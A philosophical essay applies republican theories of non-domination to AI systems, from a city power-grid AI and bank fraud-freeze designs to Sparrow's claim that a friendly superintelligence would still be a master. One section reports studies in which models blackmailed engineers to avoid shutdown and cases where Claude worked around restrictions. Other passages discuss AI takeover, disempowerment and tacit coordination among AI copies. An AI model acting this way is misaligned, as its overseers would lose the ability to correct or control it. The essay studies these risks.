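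Kolodny objects that ignorance of one's own strength is hardly an external constraint, and that a group's members are likely to discover what they could do. Pettit grants the second point but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it has already arisen.

Icardi argues that Gädeke's version of republicanism also avoids the conclusion that everyone dominates everyone, because it requires a lasting asymmetry created by social norms and practices. A chance opportunity to overpower someone then isn't domination. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that this turns the theory into an account of social hierarchy, which he thinks should have been its starting point. His own ideal is that nobody should stand as another person's inferior. He regards domination as an "unstable amalgam" of this concern and a concern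 about invasion.

Pettit's distinction between the two kinds of possibility answers the objection about groups that do not yet exist. It also covers a future takeover of the state, which is a danger in proportion to its likelihood. It is less effective against a version of the objection that Kramer makes. Government officials already exist and are organised, and together they could take away any citizen's opportunities, if necessary by killing him. This is plainly a possible-for case. To deny that citizens are unfree under every government, Pettit has to show that citizens can control their officials, and the distinction does not help him do that.

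Whenever interference is possible, people have reason for concern in proportion to its probability. Pettit claims that when an existing agent has the power to interfere, people also have a reason for concern that does not shrink as the probability falls, because they are under that agent's power now.

Power over someone is an actual fact, and Kolodny accepts that it depends partly on what its holder can do. But an actual fact may matter only because of what it is likely to cause. A dam above a village could flood it, yet villagers who know that the dam is sound have little reason to mind living below it. Pettit would say that a dam has no will, so nobody in the village lives there by its permission. His extra reason for concern is therefore an objection to living by another's permission, and his argument about flattery rests on the same objection. This distinction answers the charge that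 republicanism makes domination universal, but it gives Carter and Kramer no new reason to change their minds.

### What each side must accept about the city AI

The city AI is a clear possible-for case because it already exists and its power does not depend on strangers joining forces. So a defender of non-interference cannot dismiss the residents' complaint as one that everybody has against everybody else.

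The AI's power is harder to classify if the city has kept its manual controls. Suppose the AI could not cut off a household today but could find a way to disable the controls over a weekend, and nobody could stop it. Pettit uses the term "possible-that" for cases in which an agent lacks the resources for domination but might gain them, something like a villain who has left his gun at home. But the AI could gain them whenever it chose, without luck or help. A republican has good reason to say that an agent already has a power if it can acquire it at will and nobody could stop it. Otherwise the residents would count as undominated until the AI had finished disabling the controls.

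A city might also divide the work between three AI systems. Each could still cut off its own service, but they could shut down the city only by acting together. They form a latent team if each has reason to expect the others to join in. Three copies of the same model might have such a reason without exchanging a message, because each could work out what the others would do by considering what it would do itself.

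Defenders of the probability measure have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that a safeguard can make people less free. In the earlier example, the AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of blocking each of 100 options. Suppose engineers offer the residents a switch that would let them overrule the AI, but installing it would permanently close one option. The switch would save at most a tenth of an option on average, so by the probability measure the residents would be less free with it. They might still want the switch, perhaps because they dread a total shutdown, but they could not say they wanted it for the sake of their freedom today.

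That conclusion depends on trusting the figure of 0.1 per cent. The AI's record can't establish this figure, because it has to cover situations that have never come up, such as a serious campaign to replace the AI. A resident who thought the true figure equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent should use the average, 5.05 per cent, which puts the AI slightly behind the agency. Carter and Shnayderman note that Kramer also thinks the best way to reduce the chance of oppression is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. So in practice his view may support many of the same safeguards as Pettit's. The two views differ only on an AI whose restraint people have very good reason to trust.

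Republicans have the harder conclusion to accept about an AI that could interfere but never does. Suppose that in two cities the same messages get through, the same payments clear and the same campaigns succeed, and always will, but in one of them an AI could have stopped it all. A republican has to say that the residents of that city are less free, although nothing in their lives will ever go differently as a result. As far as freedom is concerned, she also has to prefer an agency that closes five of its residents' 100 options, subject to appeal, to an AI that closes none. She has to tell those residents that they are better placed than neighbours who have lost nothing. She can add that they do the other 95 things by right, but only if the agency has to obey the appeal body. If it could ignore that body whenever it liked, its residents would have lost five options and would still need its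 permission for the rest.

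## What it takes for a power to be under control

An appeal body protects residents only if the agency has to obey it. Republican theorists have described this kind of check in several ways, and the differences affect whether a well-aligned AI, meaning one that reliably acts in the interests of the people it deals with, dominates them. Such an AI may dominate nobody if power stops being arbitrary once it serves people's interests, but if people have to control the power themselves, the AI's good conduct is not enough to prevent domination.

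The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arbitrary power from unpredictable power and from discretionary power. A slave who has learned to predict his master is no freer for it, so a perfectly predictable AI could still dominate people. The US Congress leaves many decisions to the Federal Reserve's discretion, but this does not reduce anyone's freedom as long as the Federal Reserve has to answer for its goals and methods. An AI that uses its own judgement therefore need not dominate people.

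### Three accounts of arbitrary power

Pettit (1997) held that interference is non-arbitrary to the extent that something forces it to track "the interests and ideas" of the person who suffers it. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, explains why it would not be enough for power to track people's interests if nothing forced it to. A benevolent dictator could make laws that suited everyone's interests while giving nobody a part in making or contesting them.

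Pettit meant interests as people themselves judge them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted the interests that people openly acknowledge or are ready to acknowledge, and he thought only public discussion could show when a power was arbitrary. Because people's interests can conflict, he required the power-holder to track only the relevant ones.

An AI could meet half of this standard. Suppose it predicted what each person would say about her own interests, more accurately than her family could, and always acted on the prediction. It would track her interests as she sees them, but nothing would force it to continue. Its training might explain why it behaves this way, but that would not put it under control, just as a kind master remains a master even if his upbringing explains his kindness.

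By 2012, in *On the People's Terms*, Pettit preferred "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary". As McBride explains, "arbitrary" suggested that interference was acceptable as long as it followed rules, yet a government can discriminate against a group by following rules strictly. On Pettit's 2012 account, anyone with the power to interfere with a person dominates her unless she controls that power. Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) explains that, for Pettit, she controls it if the power-holder can interfere only on terms she imposes and in a direction she has the influence to determine. If a bank listens to a client's complaints and then does as it likes, she has some influence but no control.

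The check also has to come from outside the power-holder. Pettit does not count a power-holder's sincere belief that interference would be wrong as a check, because they may still act against it out of weakness or malice.

Republicans disagree about how much Pettit changed his theory by replacing "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the new word as a clarification, while McBride thinks it gives collective self-government a much larger role. The two accounts do differ in some cases. If a king appoints an ombudsman who forces every bank to serve its clients' interests as the clients see them, the banks' power over their clients is not arbitrary on the 1997 account, but it is still uncontrolled on the 2012 account because the clients control neither the ombudsman nor the king.

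A third formula comes from a 2017 paper by Samuel Arnold and John Harris, which Luck (2024) quotes in a discussion of friendly AI in *Freedom, AI and God*. On this formula, a power over a person, A, is arbitrary insofar as effective rules or procedures "that give A control" do not reliably constrain it. This adds the requirement that people get their control through rules or procedures. A client who persuades a bank manager gets her way once, but she has no procedure that would work again with a different manager.

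Arnold and Harris defend a version of Pettit's earlier idea that power is non-arbitrary when it tracks what is good for everyone as citizens, so control is not their test. Frank Lovett objects that this could turn the theory of domination into a theory of the common good. People also disagree about the common good, so those who lose the argument may experience power exercised in its name as someone else's will imposed on them.

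In his earlier work, Lovett required much less. He held that rules are enough if everyone concerned knows them and someone reliably enforces them, even if the people subject to them have no say. He imagined a dominant group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. He even said that apartheid might have stopped being domination, though not oppression, if it had been run strictly by explicit rules. That is hard to accept, because the people it oppressed would have had no more power to change the rules than before.

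### Good interference and checked power

Pettit (2026) distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. The first is a power that nothing checks, and the second is presumably a power to interfere in some objectionable way, such as unjustly or on a whim. He thinks people who confuse the two wrongly conclude that his definition of freedom depends on a prior view of what is good or just.

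Each can exist without the other. The city AI's power is arbitrary however good its reasons are. A tax office that picks people to audit by lottery interferes at random, yet taxpayers may control its power through a law they can change. Alignment improves what an AI does with its power but does not by itself give anyone control over that power.

Pettit makes a similar argument about states in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. Someone might justify a state's power by the benefits it brings, by the expertise and virtue of its officials, or by the fact that it does not impose an independent will on its citizens. Pettit argues that the first two are not sufficient. People under a benevolent despot may have good laws, but only while the despot is willing to provide them. The same objection would apply to a bank that defended its AI by pointing to the fraud the system has prevented or to how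 carefully it weighs each case.

### Interference at one's own request

In Pettit's drinks cupboard example, Bob can refuse to give Andrea her keys without dominating her, because he is following her instruction to return them only on a day's notice.

Bob's behaviour alone does not show whether he dominates Andrea. Simpson points out that he would dominate her if he kept the keys for the same 24 hours out of spite, or for her own good. Someone watching could not tell whether he was following her instructions until she changed them. If she reduced the notice to twelve hours, a friend who was following her instructions would hand over the keys after twelve, while a spiteful or protective friend would still make her wait the full day.

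The example also depends on Andrea having a check on Bob that does not rely on his goodwill. Since the cupboard is hers, she could call a locksmith. If only Bob's conscience made him return the keys, the check on him would be internal, and by Pettit's requirement he would dominate her in this small matter.

A spending lock is a close parallel. Suppose a client tells her bank's AI to refuse any transfer above 500 dollars and to lift the limit one day after she asks. At midnight she tries to send 2,000 dollars and the AI refuses. This is interference, but she controls it as long as the AI will lift the limit one day after she asks, whatever it estimates about her state of mind. If the AI lifted the limit only when it judged her to be calm, she would need its permission to spend her own money. She would also depend on the bank if it could remove her option to lift the limit in the next update.

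The length of the notice matters too. A client can wait out a day, but if the lock lasted ten years, or if she could never cancel it, her original request would no longer give her any control. Pettit makes a related point when he argues that a state becomes legitimate through control that its citizens share equally, rather than through their individual consent. A client gives this kind of consent when she accepts a bank's terms to open an account, but it gives her no say in what the bank does with her account afterwards.

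### Paternalism

In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit describes a paternalist who interferes with another person according to his own interpretation of her interests and discounts hers as inferior. Pettit calls this "an exemplar of domination" because the paternalist acts on his own will and not on hers.

The paternalist's judgment may be correct. Suppose an AI freezes a client's account to stop her from putting her savings into her nephew's restaurant, and the restaurant fails a year later. The AI was right about the restaurant, but she may have known the odds and cared more about helping her nephew. The AI decided what was good for her, whereas with the spending lock it carried out her own decision about that.

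Fraud makes the contrast harder to draw. A client deceived by a swindler will insist on sending him money, yet she would readily say that she does not want anyone to rob her. An AI that blocks the payment may therefore be tracking her interests as she sees them, even while she protests. The 1997 account can recognise this, but it still requires something to force the AI to stop when it is wrong about the fraud.

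### Four designs for an AI that can freeze an account

Suppose a client asks her bank to send 4,000 dollars, most of her savings, to a man she met online. The bank's AI estimates a 70 per cent chance that he is a swindler. It has the technical ability to freeze her account, and the bank could design it in four ways:

- **Own estimate:** the AI freezes the account whenever it estimates that this is best for her.
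- **Ask first:** the AI asks what she wants and why, but may ignore the answer.
- **Owner's rules:** the AI freezes accounts only when published rules tell it to, and only the bank can change the rules.
- **Reversible:** the AI can freeze the account, but either the client or an independent body can lift the freeze.

The table applies the three accounts to these designs, with Lovett's earlier view added because it differs most from the others.

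| Design | Pettit, 1997: forced to track her interests as she judges them | Pettit, 2012: controlled by those affected | Formula from Arnold and Harris, 2017: reliable procedures that give her control | Lovett's earlier view: known and enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | Arbitrary. Nothing forces the AI to follow her view. | Uncontrolled. | Arbitrary. She has no procedure to use. | Arbitrary, unless someone holds the AI to a publicly known goal. |
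| Ask first | Arbitrary. The AI learns her view but need not act on it. | Uncontrolled. She may influence the decision but cannot determine it. | Arbitrary. The procedure gives her a hearing but no control. | Arbitrary, unless rules settle what the AI must do with her answer. |
| Owner's rules | Arbitrary, unless something forces the bank to write rules that track clients' interests. | Uncontrolled by clients. The bank has the control. | Arbitrary. The rules are reliable but give her no control. | Not arbitrary, if the rules also bind the bank until it openly changes them. |
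| Reversible by the client | Not arbitrary. | Controlled. | Not arbitrary, if reversal works every time. | Not arbitrary, if the bank reliably honours the procedure. |
| Reversible by an independent body | Not arbitrary, if the body has to go by clients' own view of their interests. | Controlled only if clients share control of the body. | Not arbitrary only if clients can use the procedure to control the outcome. | Not arbitrary, if the body follows known rules. |

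The ask-first design may work well in practice. If the AI gave way to nine clients out of ten, most would be satisfied. But those nine could send their money only because the AI found their answers good enough, and the tenth could do nothing about its refusal.

Under the owner's rules, the AI has no discretion left and the power belongs to the bank. The accounts disagree most about this design. Lovett's view explains why clients would prefer published rules to a machine's changing estimates. Its weakness appears if the bank adopts a rule to freeze every transfer to one country. The AI could apply the rule without error, and families who had emigrated from that country would still be unable to send money home or do anything to change the rule.

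Letting the client lift the freeze satisfies all four views, but it protects her money least, because a deceived client may lift it at once and lose her 4,000 dollars. Republicans could accept a short delay if she had asked for one in advance, as Andrea did, or a delay that clients had adopted together on equal terms. Otherwise they have to admit that a person who controls her own account may use that control badly.

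An independent body could catch more fraud, but the client may then depend on that body. Simpson describes a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him by acting together. One is ready to interfere and the other two refuse. Simpson argues that the two who refuse plainly dominate the slave, because he would be exposed to interference if either changed their mind. A client whose account the AI has frozen is in a similar position if she cannot challenge the body's decisions, because her access to her money then depends on its willingness to help her.

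Simpson thinks this problem makes freedom as Pettit defines it impossible, because any people strong enough to restrain their government could also dominate an individual among them. He instead defends the traditional republican view that freedom requires civic virtue. The bank can reduce the problem by giving a separate body the power to lift freezes but not to impose them. That body cannot interfere with anyone whose account the AI has left alone, but the client still needs a way to challenge its refusal to lift a freeze.

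Some of the bank's decisions also affect every client at once, such as how much evidence of fraud justifies a freeze. In a bank with a million clients, no single client can control that threshold, and one who did would have power over all the others. Pettit therefore asks for an equal share of control over decisions that a whole people must live under. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties with this: hardly any citizen of a large state controls it in a meaningful way, and talk of a "fair share" brings back the moral judgement that "control" was meant to avoid. Both difficulties apply to the shared threshold, but much less to a freeze on a single account, which the client can control by herself.

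### Degrees of domination

Few real powers are completely checked or completely unchecked. Domination can vary in intensity (how freely the power-holder can interfere with a given choice) and in extent (how many choices the power covers and how much they matter).

Several features of a power affect its intensity. In his handbook chapter, Pettit distinguishes power that depends on a lucky opportunity from power that rests on a lasting inequality. If a software fault let an AI freeze accounts for one afternoon, its power over clients would be brief, whereas an AI with standing authority to freeze accounts has that power for as long as the bank allows it. The kind of interference also matters, since an AI that can stop a payment has more power over the client than one that can only add a two per cent fee. Intensity falls as interference becomes more difficult or costly, for example if the bank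 has to compensate clients for every mistaken freeze.

This explains why the owner's rules can be an improvement even though they fail every test that requires control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary society in which one man may harass another as he likes, until a new law lets him put the other man in the stocks but not whip him. The victim had no part in making the law, but his treatment no longer depends entirely on the first man's wishes. A rule that limited freezes to 48 hours would help clients in the same way. Such rules can also strengthen a dominant group while restraining its members, as the Jim Crow laws enforcing racial segregation did in the American South.

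The speed of a remedy affects intensity too. If the client can lift a freeze in ten minutes, she controls it for almost all practical purposes. If an appeal takes six weeks, she may win but still miss her rent, because nobody checked the AI's decision while she needed the money.

The extent of an AI's power over a person's account depends on what she uses the account for. An AI that can block one shopping card can affect a few purchases, while one that can freeze her wages, pension and mortgage payments can affect where she lives and which causes she can support. Pettit holds that any degree of domination takes away some freedom, but that it becomes clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties.

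He does not combine intensity and extent into one score. To count as a free person, someone needs both breadth, meaning a sufficient range of protected choices, and depth, meaning sufficient protection in each. A one-minute pause on large transfers would probably leave her with enough of both. But excellent protection for her shopping card could not make up for having none for her wages.

A bank client's alternatives matter as well. Lovett has argued that people depend less on a relationship when they can leave it easily. A client who keeps half her money at another bank has less to fear from an account freeze, and she can have her next wages paid there. If every bank used the same AI, that AI could still freeze her money after she moved it.

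## Sparrow's argument that a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

In 2023 Robert Sparrow used Pettit's definition of domination to argue that people would be unfree living beside a superintelligence that could outwit any institution trying to restrain it, even if it were friendly. A bank client who cannot escape an AI by moving her money can still go to court or complain to a regulator, but neither would help her against such a superintelligence.

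Sparrow begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky said that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who take this prospect seriously work on what they call the Friendly AI problem, how to make sure that a superintelligence stays sympathetic to people and takes account of their interests. Sparrow thinks that solving it would still leave people in the position of well-treated pets, like a dog that has the run of the house only because its owner lets it.

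His argument has seven steps:

1. Research on AI may produce a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and people could not stop it.
3. An agent with such a power dominates people, whether or not it ever interferes, unless something forces it to answer to them.
4. An AI's friendliness concerns what it wants, and gives people no way to force it to do anything.
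5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree.
6. People should want to be free.
7. So anyone who thinks the research may succeed has a strong reason to reconsider it.

Sparrow says he cannot judge how likely a superintelligence is, so he addresses his conclusion to people who think the risk is real. He also borrows their claim that nobody could stop one. If they are wrong, people could correct or switch off an unfriendly AI, so friendliness matters much less. If they are right, a friendly AI would be just as far beyond human control as an unfriendly one. Carter and Kramer would reject the third step, since they think an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that its use is likely.

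If Sparrow's argument works, the odds of making a superintelligence friendly matter less. Luck compares the decision to develop superintelligence with boarding a plane. People fly although planes sometimes crash, because a normal flight takes them where they want to go. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home however rare crashes were. The comparison holds only if staying at home is no worse, and Sparrow accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets. Luck doubts that the best outcome would be so bad, because he thinks people should want an optimal amount of freedom, which may be less than the maximum.

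### Good intentions and consultation

Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. A defender of friendly AI could object that its power would not be arbitrary, because it would interfere only when doing so was in people's interests. But on Sparrow's reading of Pettit, power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Suppose a superintelligence plans to divert a river to prevent a flood, and the farmers downstream object. Even if its forecast is perfect, it dominates the farmers unless their objection could stop or change the plan.

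The AI might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions. It would act as an executive rather than a legislature, finding efficient ways to reach goals that people had chosen. Sparrow connects this proposal with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and sees some merit in it, because AI can clearly help people pursue their own goals. But he thinks it fails for a superintelligence, because power has to be "hostage to reason" to be compatible with freedom.

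By this he means that a government must listen to reasons and justify its actions in terms its citizens accept, and that citizens who remain unconvinced can check its power, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might listen to every farmer and drop the river plan if most of them objected, but, like the bank's ask-first AI, it would be free to ignore them.

The emphasis on overthrow is less demanding than it may seem, because citizens can bring down a government without defeating its army. A government depends on many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and clerks can refuse to process orders. An AI that ran its own power stations and factories would not need anyone's cooperation. If it still depended on human workers, they would have some power over it, however intelligent it was.

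### Sparrow's use of the eyeball test

Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. He doubts that looking into a superintelligence's security cameras would reassure anyone. He expects people to pander to the superintelligence, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them, and to find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

For Sparrow, the test shows whether people feel dominated, and he assumes that their feelings are usually accurate. Pettit's version depends on whether they have reason to be afraid. People might come to trust a friendly AI completely. They would then pass a test based on feelings, but they could still have reason to fear the AI and so fail Pettit's.

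The prediction about pandering fits some AIs better than others. Pets gain by pleasing their owners because owners respond to affection. People would have a similar reason to please an AI that might withdraw its help from those who annoyed it. But they would gain nothing by flattering an AI whose goodwill didn't depend on how anyone behaved.

Sparrow adds that people cannot have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they would not be its equals. Here he confuses equal ability with equal standing. A brilliant lawyer and a neighbour who left school at fourteen can look each other in the eye because the law protects both of them. The lawyer's intelligence would threaten their equality only if it let him escape the law. Sparrow's appeal to the eyeball test therefore depends on his claim that nobody could restrain a superintelligence, and is not an independent argument.

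### An AI that could not want to interfere

Some versions of the Friendly AI problem require a guarantee that the AI will never act against people's interests, so it would have to want to serve them from the start and never want to change that desire. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas about freedom. He replies that the AI would still dominate people because it could "eat" them if it wanted to. But he also says that human freedom would survive if the AI were unable to act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

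The reply and the concession are hard to combine. An AI that cannot want to eat people would still be able to eat them if it wanted to, since it has the same strength and skill as an AI that can want to. If that is enough for domination, the concession is a mistake. Sparrow can keep both only if a guarantee differs from an inability in a way that matters. The difference might be that a guarantee is only a very reliable prediction about what the AI will choose, like a prediction that a kind master will stay kind, while an inability means that the AI could not choose otherwise.

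Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, draws a related distinction between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling the options available to it. He describes motivation control as aiming to prevent "rogue" behaviour even where the AI could succeed at it. An AI that met this aim could still be a master, though a kind one with a very reliable character. Controlling its options would reduce its power directly, for example by keeping manual controls on the grid.

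The table applies these differences to the AI that runs the invented city's electricity.

| Why the AI doesn't cut the power | Would it succeed if it tried? | Could it come to want to? | Does it dominate the residents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses not to. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its training has made it very reluctant. | Yes | Yes, in unusual situations or after retraining | Yes, though perhaps less |
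| Its design permanently rules out the desire. | Yes | No | No, by Sparrow's concession |
| Residents can restore the supply at once. | No | Yes | No, as far as electricity is concerned |

Whether Sparrow should make his concession depends on whether being unable to want something removes the power to do it. On one common analysis, an agent can do anything it would succeed at if it tried. By that standard, the AI keeps all its power. But the analysis also implies that a man who is physically able to climb a ladder, but too terrified of heights to bring himself to try, can climb it. Most people would say that he can't.

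Republicans have their own reason to agree with the ordinary view. Pettit doesn't count conscience as a check because a power-holder may act against it, but an AI that could never form the desire to interfere would never lapse in this way. It also makes little sense to say that people live by its permission, because a doorkeeper gives permission only if he could refuse it, and this AI could never want to refuse. In that respect it is more like the sound dam above the village than like a kind master. So a complete and permanent inability to want something plausibly does remove the power to do it.

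Even so, Sparrow's version of the concession is too generous. An AI that could not want to act against people's interests might still freeze a client's savings to stop her from putting them into her nephew's restaurant, believing this was good for her. It might also sacrifice one district to benefit humanity. To leave people free, it would have to be unable to want to interfere with anyone in a way that person did not control. It would also have to be unable to want to give its power to someone else or build a successor without the same limits.

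### Luck's reply about agency

Sparrow doubts that an AI incapable of forming certain desires would be an agent, and he thinks that if it were not an agent, it would not be "genuinely" intelligent either. Luck replies that decent people have similar limits. He hopes his readers are at present incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child just for fun, yet they are still agents. Luck acknowledges that Sparrow may have in mind an AI that lacks many more desires, but he answers that people usually regard God as an agent, although a perfectly good being could not form any immoral desire.

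Luck is right about agency, since every agent with a settled character has some things it could not want to do. Even if Luck were wrong, Sparrow would gain little. In Pettit's theory, only agents can dominate, so a system that was not an agent would dominate nobody, and it could still perform as well as people had hoped. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Sparrow uses, is about cognitive performance and does not require a wide range of desires.

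The torture example shows less about power. An adult alone on an island with a child might be unable to want to torture the child for fun but still able to withhold food out of anger. The child would still be at the adult's mercy in almost everything else. The inability also might not last, because a brain injury or years of indoctrination can change what a person is able to want.

A friendly AI's inability to interfere would have to be much broader, and it would have to last. If only an unlikely accident could give the AI a desire to interfere, the danger would be one of Pettit's "possible-that" cases rather than present domination. If its developer could give it that desire by retraining it, people would depend on the developer's goodwill.

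Sparrow also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Even if designers succeeded, he thinks they would create another danger, because they would be setting the AI's idea of what is good for people, and nobody could correct it if it differed from people's own. Bostrom illustrates a badly specified goal with a paperclip-making AI that uses people as raw material. A ban on interference would be safer in one respect, since an AI that cannot override people has less need for a correct theory of what is good for them. But designers would still have to settle the disputes over manipulation and omissions.

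### How firmly training fixes an AI's behaviour

Developers train current models on examples and rewards and then test how they behave, rather than writing desires into them directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well such training works on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down.

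The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, each with an AI that behaved well. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they used answers that also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got a similar result from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. This training also improved the model's behaviour more broadly, although the conversations were very different from the tests.

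Another experiment used stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants it to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Such improvements lasted through further training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would survive training that rewarded harmful behaviour.

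These results show that training can make bad behaviour much rarer, but not that it can make a model unable to want to behave badly. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored zero on the tests for this kind of misconduct, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee safety in every situation. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If a person is truly unable to want to torture a child, calling her by a different name does not change that.

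Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases from outside fictional dilemmas in which Claude took actions its developers had not intended, including working around restrictions. The known cases had minimal impact, and Anthropic considered them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. They show that a trained model may get around a limit its developers expected it to respect, though they are not evidence that Claude wants power over people. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which removed an option instead of relying on the model's motives.

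In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character, he wrote, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice conversations are an encouraging exception, but a permanent inability would have to hold in every context.

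It would also be hard to verify that an AI could not want to interfere. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may learn less by reading what a model writes. They would need to examine its internal workings, and researchers are still developing reliable ways to do that.

All this evidence comes from models far less capable than a superintelligence, and better methods may come. So far, training has changed how likely models are to misbehave without making them unable to do so. On Carter and Kramer's measure, people can be freer when misbehavior is less likely, but Sparrow thinks their freedom would require that the AI be unable to misbehave.

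### Whether powerful AI means disempowered people

Sparrow moves quickly from how much a superintelligence could achieve to how much power it would have over people. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich gains power-to, and so do the patients she saves. But whenever one side dominates another, the dominated side loses power.

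The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to. Money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all try to get them. This does not mean that people must lose power as AI gains it. Bales points out that someone who draws this conclusion is using "power" in two senses. Power-over is not always domination. He borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who controls how a team trains, but with the players' consent and for their benefit.

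Bales describes three ways in which people could lose power to AI:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves.
- **Disenfranchisement:** people lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines AI systems that leave people most of Earth's resources and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People could live well but would have no say in most of what happened. If they had weapons that would survive an attack and let them retaliate, even a selfish AI might leave them alone because it would lose more than it gained by conquering Earth. By republican standards, the threat of retaliation would be an outside check on the AI, although the AI would still be far more powerful. Sparrow would probably reply that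 a superintelligence could find a way to disable the weapons.

Bales is unsure whether very capable AI systems would rule people. Weak systems could not, while very strong ones would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human resistance. Only systems in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two would have a reason to control people, and even they might do better by trading. A system with unlimited goals could still ruin people's lives by taking the resources they need. Bales's doubts do not undermine Sparrow's argument, because Sparrow objects to an AI having the power to rule people, which it would have even if it were so strong that it had no reason to use it.

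Bales largely agrees with Sparrow about unused power. If AI systems became capable and numerous enough, ran crucial military and economic systems and used them to gain wealth and political power, they could plausibly control people whenever they wished. Bales mentions one possible exception, that AI systems might create institutions to limit their members' power over people, but he thinks this unlikely because he assumes that the systems do not care about human flourishing.

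The exception is more plausible for the AI Sparrow has in mind, because a friendly AI would care. It would still not be enough for Pettit, because people would depend on institutions that only the AI systems controlled, like bank clients whose only protection is an ombudsman appointed by a king.

Bales and Dung disagree about how likely AI systems are to gain so much power. Bales considers the arguments for the most extreme scenarios speculative. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that misaligned AI will disempower humanity by 2100, partly because doing so would help with a wide range of goals. His argument is about misaligned AI, so it gives no reason to expect a friendly one to seize power.

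But a friendly AI may not have to seize power. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* discusses an argument by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues that people could lose influence as machines become more competitive than them in almost every role in society, even if AI systems make no coordinated attempt to gain power. The city AI got its position in much the same way, because the city handed over the work and kept no alternative. An AI no more intelligent than a good engineer could dominate such a city if its residents could neither overrule it nor manage without it.

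## Whether domination by a benevolent AI would be bad

Whether a friendly superintelligence would dominate people is a separate question from how much that would matter. Some people don't mind the prospect. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people want "to be the family pet" and be looked after all the time. Luck does not go that far, but argues that losing some freedom to such an AI might not be bad if it were the right kind of agent.

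### Luck's comparison with God

Luck reduces Sparrow's case to three premises and then puts God in the place of the AI:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want God to exist.

It follows that people should not want God to exist. Luck calls someone who accepts this an anti-theist and someone who wants God to exist a pro-theist, whether or not either believes God exists. A pro-theist has to reject at least one premise.

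The comparison works with any God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a God would also be perfectly good, because he would always know the best action and nothing irrational would keep him from taking it. Even a God who had never intervened in the world would dominate people by Sparrow's tests, since he could intervene and they could not overthrow him.

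A believer might answer that God dominates nobody because he cannot want to do wrong. But a perfectly good being might still want to flood a valley for an excellent reason, whatever the people living there thought. Their homes would depend on a judgement they did not control, so the parallel with a friendly AI still holds.

Some people accept the conclusion. The nineteenth-century anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote that if God existed, it would be necessary to abolish him. Luck's comparison gives someone like Bakunin no reason to reject Sparrow's argument. The comparison may also sway other readers for a bad reason. Luck cites research by Karataş and Cutright in which thinking about God made people more favourable to AI, and he hopes to draw on that association, but it is not evidence that an AI would deserve the same trust.

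Pro-theists can also reject the second premise. A believer can want to be free and still want God to exist on balance, because she thinks God's love or justice is worth the loss of freedom. In the same way, someone who wants to save money can also want a child, even though raising one is expensive. This reply is weaker as a defense of friendly AI, because people might get much of what an AI offers without putting themselves in its power.

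Luck makes a similar argument about aliens. Suppose a distant civilisation could interfere in human affairs but is so benevolent that it would do so only when it was right to. He thinks it would be strikingly self-centred to wish that no such civilisation existed. But a person can be glad that the aliens exist and still wish they were unable to take over the Earth. Although a believer can't wish this about God, since a powerless God would not be God, people can wish it about an AI, whose developers could build a less capable system or keep it away from the electricity grid.

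### Two futures

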